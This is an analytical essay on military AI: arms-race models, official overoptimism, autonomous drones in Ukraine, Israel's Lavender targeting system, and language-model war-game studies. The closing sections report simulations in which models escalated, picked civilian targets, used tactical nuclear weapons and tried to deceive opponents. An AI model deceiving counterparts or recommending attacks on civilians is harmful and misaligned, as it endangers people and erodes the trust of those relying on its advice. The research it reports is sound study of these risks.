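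The underlying pattern is the security dilemma, which Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies to military AI. He cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who asked why a state should mind making its rivals less safe. A less secure rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both may spend a great deal of money without changing the balance between them.

Rival militaries that automate may change war for the worse. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared France was doing the same. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much. He worries that automation could have a similar result if each side delegates more decisions to machines to keep up with the other, until leaders can no longer limit or stop the fighting.

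Something similar has already happened in financial markets, where automated trading in milliseconds has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too fast, but nobody can impose such a pause on two armies. But commanders want to control their own forces, and Scharre considers this a real incentive against delegating too much. The security dilemma explains why states might automate more than is good for them, but not how far they will go.

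### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to work out how much danger competition could create by itself. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model could apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
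- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, a team gains little by taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team would mind a rival's success. At *e* = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

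The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

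*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Putting some numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
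|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

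More surprisingly, the race never becomes more dangerous when all the teams are ignorant of everyone's capabilities. If every team knows them, the leading team can take full precautions when its lead is large, but it has to cut them to stay ahead when a rival is close behind.

The model covers only information about capability, so its result does not mean that arms inspections are dangerous. Inspectors could also tell each side how careful the other is being, which would help them reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, and they note that secrecy can hinder trust.

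The model fits weapons imperfectly. An arms competition has no finishing line, and the state that comes second still gets a useful weapon. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, while an accident with a weapon may mostly harm people in another country. Most importantly here, the model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous cutting safety is. It therefore shows that rivalry alone could produce terrible decisions, but because it leaves out error, it is no evidence that rivalry rather than error produced any actual decision.

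### An example with a mistake in it

The next example uses invented numbers and allows for error. Two states, A and B, are developing the same kind of autonomous weapon, and each can either test it fully or field it early. A state that fields early takes 3 points of military advantage from the other. Fielding early also adds a probability *p* of an accident, perhaps a clash that neither government wanted, in which each side loses 10 points. The table lists A's expected result first, then B's.

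| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 0, 0 | −3 − 10*p*, 3 − 10*p* |
| A fields early | 3 − 10*p*, −3 − 10*p* | −20*p*, −20*p* |

Fielding early changes each state's result by 3 − 10*p*, whatever the other does. Each state therefore gains by fielding early whenever *p* is below 0.3. But if both do, the shifts in advantage cancel out, and each is left with −20*p*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and both governments know it. Each gains 1 point by fielding early, so both do, and both end up at −4 instead of 0. An expert who explains the risk to them changes nothing, because they have already taken it into account. An agreement could help if a state lost 2 points by breaking it, since fielding early would then leave it 1 point worse off. This is the purely structural explanation, and it is roughly why campaigners want a treaty.

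The foresight explanation applies if *p* is really 0.4 but both governments believe it is 0.2. They field early and end up at −8. This time the expert can help. A government that learns the true figure will see that fielding early leaves it 1 point worse off, and it will test fully even if it does not trust its rival. If both governments learn the truth, they end up at 0 without any agreement.

If only A learns the truth, it tests fully but still ends up at −7, because B's weapon can cause an accident that hurts both. That gives A a selfish reason to share what it knows about safety, which is part of what Danzig had proposed.

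Governments can also be wrong about the advantage. Suppose both know that *p* is again 0.2, but they believe supporters' promises that fielding the weapon early shifts 3 points when it really shifts only 1. Fielding early then leaves each state 1 point worse off whatever the other does. An outsider who saw two rivals rushing an unsafe weapon into service would probably blame the rivalry, although both would have held back if they had judged the weapon more realistically. It therefore matters whether officials tend to overestimate new weapons.

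### Why officials expect too much

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) that American officials often misjudge new weapons. He describes several that their supporters called revolutionary. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on a gun that fired projectiles with electricity, and cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. An Air Force Secretary suggested that a laser carried by a Boeing 747 might one day rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates later pointed out that the aircraft would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, and the Pentagon put it into storage.

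One cause is the planning fallacy, in which people base their estimates on the best case for their own project and ignore how similar projects turned out. Another is motivated reasoning, in which people demand less evidence for a conclusion they like. Lin cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who says that people ask whether they *can* believe good news but whether they *must* believe bad news. Caspar Weinberger, Defence Secretary under President Reagan, came close to admitting such reasoning when he said that the missile shield was so desirable that the country "can and will find solutions" to any problems.

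A machine learning system can look promising until someone tests it under new conditions. Lin describes an experimental program for recognising missiles, which engineers had trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. An official who had seen only the original conditions could honestly have believed that the program was ready.

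But Lin also gives reasons for managers' optimism that have little to do with psychology. A programme manager who reports problems frankly may lose money to a competing programme, so managers may deliberately exaggerate their programmes' prospects, which scholars call strategic misrepresentation. The armed services also compete with each other, and Lin repeats a joke that the Navy's adversary may be Russia or China but its enemy is the Air Force. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, found a belief within the programme that managers had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

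Lin concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager who praises a technology in public believes what he is saying. His article therefore supports the foresight explanation less than it first appears to, since some managers may feign their optimism and others may hold it only because their careers depend on it. His remedies include independent technical reviews, red teams, and fixed points at which officials must decide whether to continue, all of which change how organisations work as well as what officials know.

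Testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors to fly like a plane, was cut short without any race against another country. Its developers had planned 103 tests of a dangerous effect in which the rotors lose lift during a fast descent, but schedule pressure led them to carry out only 33. In April 2000 the effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre cites the programme manager's admission that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. He makes the fair point that nobody had knowingly accepted that many deaths for the sake of the aircraft, because developers of a new technology do not know its accident rate.

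Armed forces also tolerate accidents at a level that might shock civilians. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the forces. Some commanders may therefore accept a weapon's risks because they regard accidents as part of preparing for war, not because they have misjudged the risks or given in to pressure. That attitude is reasonable when the people at risk are mostly soldiers who have accepted the risk, but much less so when an accident could start a war.

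### A long-run consequence that officials missed

Most of Lin's cases concern weapons that did not work well enough, whereas critics of autonomous weapons worry more about what will happen if the weapons do work. Lin touches on this by citing Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Forecasters can picture direct uses fairly easily, but indirect effects appear later and depend on how others respond. For example, instead of electrocuting enemy soldiers, militaries came to use electricity in radios, radar and computers.

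His best example of a harmful long-run effect is MIRV, a technology that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States deployed it in the early 1970s to offset the growing Soviet missile force, and officials assumed that nobody would match American miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union did so within about five years, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Each side could now use a fraction of its land-based missiles to destroy most of the other's, so both had a stronger reason to fire first in a crisis.

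Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had already named this mistake in 1969 as the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that an opponent will have no answer to a new weapon. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask for a halt to such deployments on both sides. Henry Kissinger, who was President Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed the missiles, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through their implications more carefully.

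Kissinger's regret supports the foresight explanation, but the warnings had been public, and the government he had advised badly wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Lin thinks that officials believed the advantage would last because they wanted it to. If so, the rivalry gave officials a motive to misjudge, and rivalry and misjudgement were not really competing causes. In the invented example, *p* is the same however much the two states fear each other, but a frightened government in real life may also talk itself into a lower estimate of *p*.

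### Why war planners ignored fire

Organisations can also fail to see a danger because nobody in them has the job of measuring it. The sociologist Lynn Eden studied one example, American planning for nuclear war. Allied bombing in the Second World War started huge fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet for more than fifty years American plans considered only blast damage, according to the Belfer Center's *Whole World on Fire*, a synopsis of her book. Some researchers have since concluded that fires started by modern nuclear weapons would often be considerably more destructive than the blast.

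Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), traces this to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. An air force that aims at particular factories needs to know what an explosion will do to a particular building. The Air Force paid for blast studies, hired blast experts, and became very good at predicting blast damage. Experts outside the military also concentrated on blast. Planners could say that fire was too unpredictable to include, which was partly true because nobody had put as much effort into predicting it.

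Because its plans left out fire, the government bought far more nuclear weapons than it would otherwise have "needed" and underestimated what a nuclear war would do, as VQR's review of *Whole World on Fire* points out. Officials came close to including fire in the early 1990s but in the end did not.

A hostile review, Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire*, argues that newcomers to a field sometimes "discover" what specialists already know and conclude that somebody has hidden it. The reviewer accuses Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol, who worked with her on part of the book, of having no basis except conspiracy for saying that planners deliberately ignored fire. If specialists did know about fire, that is a good objection to any claim that nobody knew. But Eden's main argument assumes only that an organisation kept improving the calculations it already knew how to make, which requires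 no conspiracy.

The planners misjudged the damage, as the foresight explanation predicts, but they did so because of what their organisation paid people to study. Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains rather little, since a more accurate estimate would have helped the United States to plan a nuclear war. Better estimates became available around the time that the Soviet Union collapsed, but neither they nor the end of the rivalry changed the plans.

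Eden's account fits the American rules on autonomous weapons quite well. Directive 3000.09 requires tests for unintended engagements, so the Pentagon has an office, a budget and a method for finding them. The directive requires no study of spread or escalation, so there is less reason to expect anyone to become good at predicting them. Eden's evidence comes from a case about nuclear bombs, so it cannot prove this inference. If the inference is right, even conscientious weapons offices will have few studies of spread and escalation in their files, which researchers could check.

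An office and a method are also not enough. In a 2019 assessment, which Scharre quotes, RAND found that the Pentagon's procedures for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of these systems, particularly where failures could kill people. In May 2021 Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered a new testing framework, so in this case the Pentagon did respond to information about a danger, namely that its own systems might not work.

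### Whether to call it an arms race

Campaigners and generals often say that countries are in an AI arms race. A 2015 open letter from AI researchers warned that one was almost inevitable if any major military power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's acquisition chief, used the idea of an arms race to argue that the Pentagon should move faster.

Scharre thought both were using the wrong term. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by competition between them. Defence budgets normally grew by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent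 of its budget. AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, seven times that estimate, to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent.

He also argued that AI is more like electricity than like a missile, because it has many uses and nobody can count it. He thought the phrase itself could do harm, because officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests, and their rivals may hear about it and do the same. This "race to the bottom" on safety could happen even if military spending stayed flat. Scharre still saw competition as dangerous, and he wanted the United States to keep adopting AI, test it much better, and try to persuade other countries to do likewise.

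A slow bureaucracy offers limited protection against such a race, because a programme can waste years on paperwork and still rush the part that matters for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first deployment, yet the Pentagon started producing it before its first test flight, a decision the department's head of acquisition later called malpractice.

Later writers were less reluctant to use the term. In January 2025 CNAS, Scharre's think tank, published a commentary by Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko whose title referred to an "accelerating autonomous arms race" in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the commentary as evidence that wars between smaller powers speed up the development of military AI and lead others to spend on autonomous systems. It also cites a 2026 RAND study which found that large numbers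 of uncrewed systems may become better value as the systems get cheaper and more capable. If leaders conclude that numbers decide wars, they will feel pressure to build more than their rivals.

Cheap weapons also make total spending a poor way to detect an arms race. A country could buy a million drones at $500 each for $500 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of a $700 billion budget. Wallace's test would miss this enormous change in its forces. The test is sensible for battleships, which are expensive and easy to count, but for small drones it would be better to look at how many each side builds and whether each is responding to the other.

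Kempkey and colleagues nevertheless take Scharre's objection seriously. They are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development of military AI, and they think the competition will probably intensify. They leave open whether this makes a war between great powers more likely. Past arms races were most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. But arms races do not reliably cause wars, and cheap drones may favour defenders by making it ruinously expensive to attack with massed tanks. Some of the spending may also be ordinary modernisation that would have happened without a rival.

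Rivalry may also make governments more careful about certain risks. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, studied how the United States has tried to control the private companies that develop much of its military AI. They argue that rapid technological change encourages governments to leave companies alone, because officials lack the expertise to direct them. Strong competition with other states, in their view, makes governments less willing to let companies make their own decisions, partly to prevent the technology from spreading to rivals.

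This kind of control targets a real long-run danger, but it does not make a weapon safer to use. A government worried about China might guard a drone's software closely and still deploy the drone before testing it fully.

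## 2022 to 2024: how the wars in Ukraine and Gaza changed what was built

In the spring of 2020, fighters loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli while Turkish drones attacked them. In a report published in March 2021, a UN panel of experts named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, as one of the weapons involved. By June, newspapers were asking whether a machine had hunted people down by itself for the first time. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said that the incident, if confirmed, would be the first use of "killer robots" in war.

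The panel had claimed less than this. In the passage, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 attacked convoys and retreating fighters, which leaves open which of them hit what. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say that any particular attack took place without that link, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The Verge took "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces in general, but the panel used the phrase for their Pantsir air-defence systems.

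It is also unclear how the panel could have known. War and the pandemic kept its members from travelling, so they relied mostly on testimony and social media, according to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, they could hardly have told whether an operator was in control. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. He pointed out elsewhere that the drone looks the same whether it is operating autonomously or under human control.

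The chief executive of STM, which makes the drone, denied that it had attacked autonomously and stressed that an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, but accepted that the capability was technically possible. Both men had an interest in reassuring customers, though STM itself advertised machine learning that worked against vehicles and people. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* sensibly put the drone in a grey area, since people had at least programmed the mission.

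The legal difficulty in Libya existed whether or not a person triggered the attack, because retreating soldiers include the wounded and those trying to surrender. Like the ICRC, the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) doubts that a machine can reliably spare such soldiers, but it argues that commanders could avoid most of the danger to civilians by using such a drone only where they expect no civilians.

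### Jamming and the last kilometre

Two years later the war in Ukraine gave both armies a practical reason to do without the data link. Their most common attack drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio using video from the drone's camera. A jammer cuts the pilot off by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from March 2025, officials and manufacturers describe portable jammers that protect a valuable vehicle out to about 200 or 300 metres, where the pilot would be making his last corrections. Hills can also block the signal as the drone descends. Even a good picture may arrive two or three seconds late, by which time a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour has moved 33 to 50 metres.

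Some of the people who wrote military requirements had not expected heavy jamming. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to a US military requirement from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan who rarely jammed anything. The X2 used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming, as Skydio says it had warned. The requirement was written with the previous enemy in mind, which is a different fault from the one critics allege, that designers think only about the human enemy.

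Terminal guidance allows a drone to complete the attack without the radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that costs about $50 to $100 and fits on the front of an ordinary drone. The pilot flies to the area and looks for a target as usual. When he sees a truck, he flips a switch and a red square appears around it on his screen. One algorithm then follows the truck in the video, another flies the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline as it moves. In VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link still works, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

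The drone can therefore continue without its human operator once it locks on. CSIS found that the distance at which drones lock on had grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. In 72 seconds, the crew of a targeted truck could climb out with their hands up, but if the link had been lost, nobody could call the drone off. Under American policy, such a drone is still semi-autonomous because a person chose that particular truck.

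### What is known about hit rates

The people CSIS interviewed said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These numbers are at least consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs on average

1/*p*

drones for each success, which is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher.

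But the numbers come from people who make, sell or buy the technology, not from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. "Success" means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The best pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so the benefit must depend heavily on the pilot. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the latest AI-guided drones were still less accurate than skilled humans, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 70 or 80 percent.

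Soldiers have given more modest evidence that the guidance is useful. Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* quotes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the guidance. People in the industry admitted in the same article that the software often needed more work. One hit does not establish a success rate, and pilots who miss are less likely to be interviewed.

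These drones were also uncommon. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one in 200 of the nearly two million it built that year. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 review by the Institute for the Study of War, described Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has picked it. The drone's developers had announced serial production only the month before.

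Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold that year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Without a starting figure, the tenfold rise doesn't show how common these strikes are. The ministry had also run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres. A standard test is progress because it would let buyers compare products without relying on manufacturers' claims.

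### From following a target to finding one

In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian programmer described existing systems as having "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, navigation and terminal guidance. Some drones now seem to go further. In Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described a system that automates 95 percent of the work of intercepting an uncrewed attack drone. An operator still picks the target and gives the order.

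The Hornet is a Ukrainian drone that attacks supply routes far behind the front. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, who said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them. If so, the crew chooses the area and the kind of target, and the drone selects the individual truck. That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon by the Geneva description, unless an operator approves each strike over a link, which Brown's account leaves open. Ukraine said in 2025 that a human must make any decision to strike.

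Software that looks for targets by itself compares what the camera sees with stored examples. Unlike terminal guidance, it can find a match in the wrong place, and there may be no one to notice. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives this as a reason to keep an operator, because a drone that goes wrong during a 200-kilometre flight could threaten civilians or its own side.

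Something like this may have happened on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators said the drone carried a small AI computer and no radio antenna and had chosen its final target itself, according to a New York Times report repeated in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but someone could have programmed the petrol station's location before launch. The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* cites the analyst Rob Lee, who said in December 2026 that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, but that Russia wanted to build AI into more of its drones and missiles in 2027.

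Even specialists struggle to describe how autonomous current weapons are. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from summer 2026, says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and uses this to argue that the United States should move faster. The first claim is more cautious and fits the other evidence better.

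### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In Gaza, Israeli aircraft could reach any point in the territory within minutes, but after Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, the army wanted more targets than its analysts could supply. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a story by the journalist Yuval Abraham describing a system called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

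According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and then allowed officers to treat its output much like an order when the target was a suspected junior militant. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. Other software reported when a target had entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family.

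The Israeli army denied most of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute remains unresolved because the officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The two accounts overlap somewhat, since analysts can in practice follow a database's rankings of people even if it is officially only a tool.

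On either account, Lavender was a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, because it produced names and people then chose the bomb, the time and the house. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Geneva text was written mainly for such systems.

It matters here because the officers' account describes a human in the loop who contributed very little. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve all 37,000 in

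37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 206 hours,

or about five working weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it, although the army did not attack everyone it listed. A check of whether the target is male can catch an error only when the system has marked a woman. A relative of a militant, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone, would pass.

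The crew of a Phalanx gun has only seconds to act because a missile is coming. An officer who took 20 seconds to judge a man at home in Gaza faced no comparable deadline, so the army could have chosen a slower check. The officers also say that the army measured the error rate before it went ahead. If they are right, someone foresaw these deaths and decided they were acceptable.

### Replicator

The United States was watching the war in Ukraine and worrying about China. In August 2023 Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. She wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, and to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on the programme over two years.

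"Autonomous" had a broad meaning here. One of the first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine was already using and whose operator normally selects the target. The Pentagon kept other items on the list secret, so it is unclear how many could have selected targets without a person. Every item on the list remained subject to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had revised that January.

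The Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of systems instead of thousands by the deadline, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. Some American officers now see the programme as a useful trial run. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, replaced it in late 2025, and the Pentagon soon began planning an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The goals Hicks announced were a quantity and a date. A manager who delays delivery to investigate a fault will look worse by both measures, although neither prevents careful testing, and such testing may even have caused part of the shortfall. Congress also could not have used these measures to tell whether other countries were responding with fleets of their own.

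### How people use a machine's advice

Ukraine and Israel both promise that a person decides, and the United States requires "appropriate" human judgment, so how well these policies work depends largely on how people treat a computer's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants looked at aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested.

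People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. The description of the system and people's confidence in themselves also affected their reactions.

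A short course may not solve the problem. CSIS reports that Ukrainian soldiers can learn to use AI-guided drones in between 30 minutes and a day, and praises this because it lets more soldiers fly them. But a day may be just enough to move a soldier from suspicion to overconfidence. This is a guess, because the study's participants were members of the public who faced no danger and killed nobody. Real operators also see their drones miss, and may come to distrust them. However, Patriot crews also trusted their computers too much, even though they had trained for far longer.

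### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have also begun to buy language models for planning. In March 2025, the Pentagon awarded the Thunderforge project to a group that included Scale AI and Microsoft. The project uses language models to draft plans and compare courses of action under human oversight. Several research groups have studied what advice such models might give.

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known of these war games in 2024, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each day for two weeks, eight invented countries, all played by the same language model, chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three starting points, one of which involved no conflict. All five models escalated at least some of the time, often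 by building up arms, and the escalation was hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The model that chose the most violent actions was a version of GPT-4 that its developers had not yet trained to behave like an assistant, and it would not be sensible to deploy it in that state.

In another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models made quite similar broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' decisions also did not change significantly even when the researchers told them that the players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

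In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions to see which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 would choose to attack. All three models at times selected civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

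Results from newer models are no more reassuring. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, for which he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing. The models also reasoned carefully about their opponents' beliefs and tried to deceive them.

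These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the researchers decide which actions are available, what counts as winning and how the crisis begins. A game about a nuclear standoff will produce more use of nuclear weapons than a game about fishing rights. The models have also learned from novels and histories in which crises usually end dramatically, and they may treat the exercise as fiction. The games involve no real deaths, no objections from generals and no time for leaders to go home and reconsider. Payne's game also differs too much from Rivera's for the two to show whether models have become more warlike since 2024.

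Simulations are better at disproving a claim of safety than at supporting one. If a supplier promises that its model will never recommend bombing civilians, a single run in which it does so is enough to refute the promise. Good behaviour proves much less. A model that starts a nuclear war in 26 percent of games would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through ten games without one, since

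0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05.

After ten peaceful games, the true rate could therefore still be one that no government would accept. Comparing models in the same game is more informative, and Drinkall's comparisons suggest that the choice of supplier affects how much harm to civilians the advice allows. He does not claim to predict how models behave once a military has adapted them.

### What Ukrainian officials foresaw

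Of the wartime designers, Ukraine's had the best excuse for neglecting the long run. Officials told CSIS that they aimed to take soldiers out of direct combat because Ukraine had far fewer people to lose than Russia. Fedorov gave the same reason in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, after President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. He said that robots and drones should fight wherever possible, as "the way to save the lives of our soldiers". He had earlier told The Guardian that Ukraine was striving for full autonomy.

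Some of those in charge did consider consequences beyond the war. Robert Brovdi, who has commanded Ukraine's drone forces since June 2025, told The Daily Telegraph that humanity was "losing control" of AI in weapons, though he called this a subjective opinion. He has continued to use such weapons. A country that might cease to exist takes an enormous risk by giving up an effective weapon, so even a designer who considered every future harm to other countries might reasonably have built the drones. On that view, Ukraine accepted the long-run risks and did not obviously give them too little weight.

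The timing also supports the structural explanation. Invasion and jamming can explain why Ukraine began to automate when it did, but campaigners' warnings about autonomous weapons cannot, because governments had been hearing them since well before 2022. However, the case does not isolate the effect of the war, because cheap computers and good image recognition arrived in the same years and would have given even a country at peace a reason to automate.

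Designers' precautions were mostly against Russia. VGI-9 needs a PIN before each mission so that soldiers who capture a drone cannot use its targeting. Companies encrypt their software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. But cheap parts, open-source code and a day's training would be just as useful to an armed group or a drug cartel. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. They add that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports, and that human skill has spread so far, not AI.

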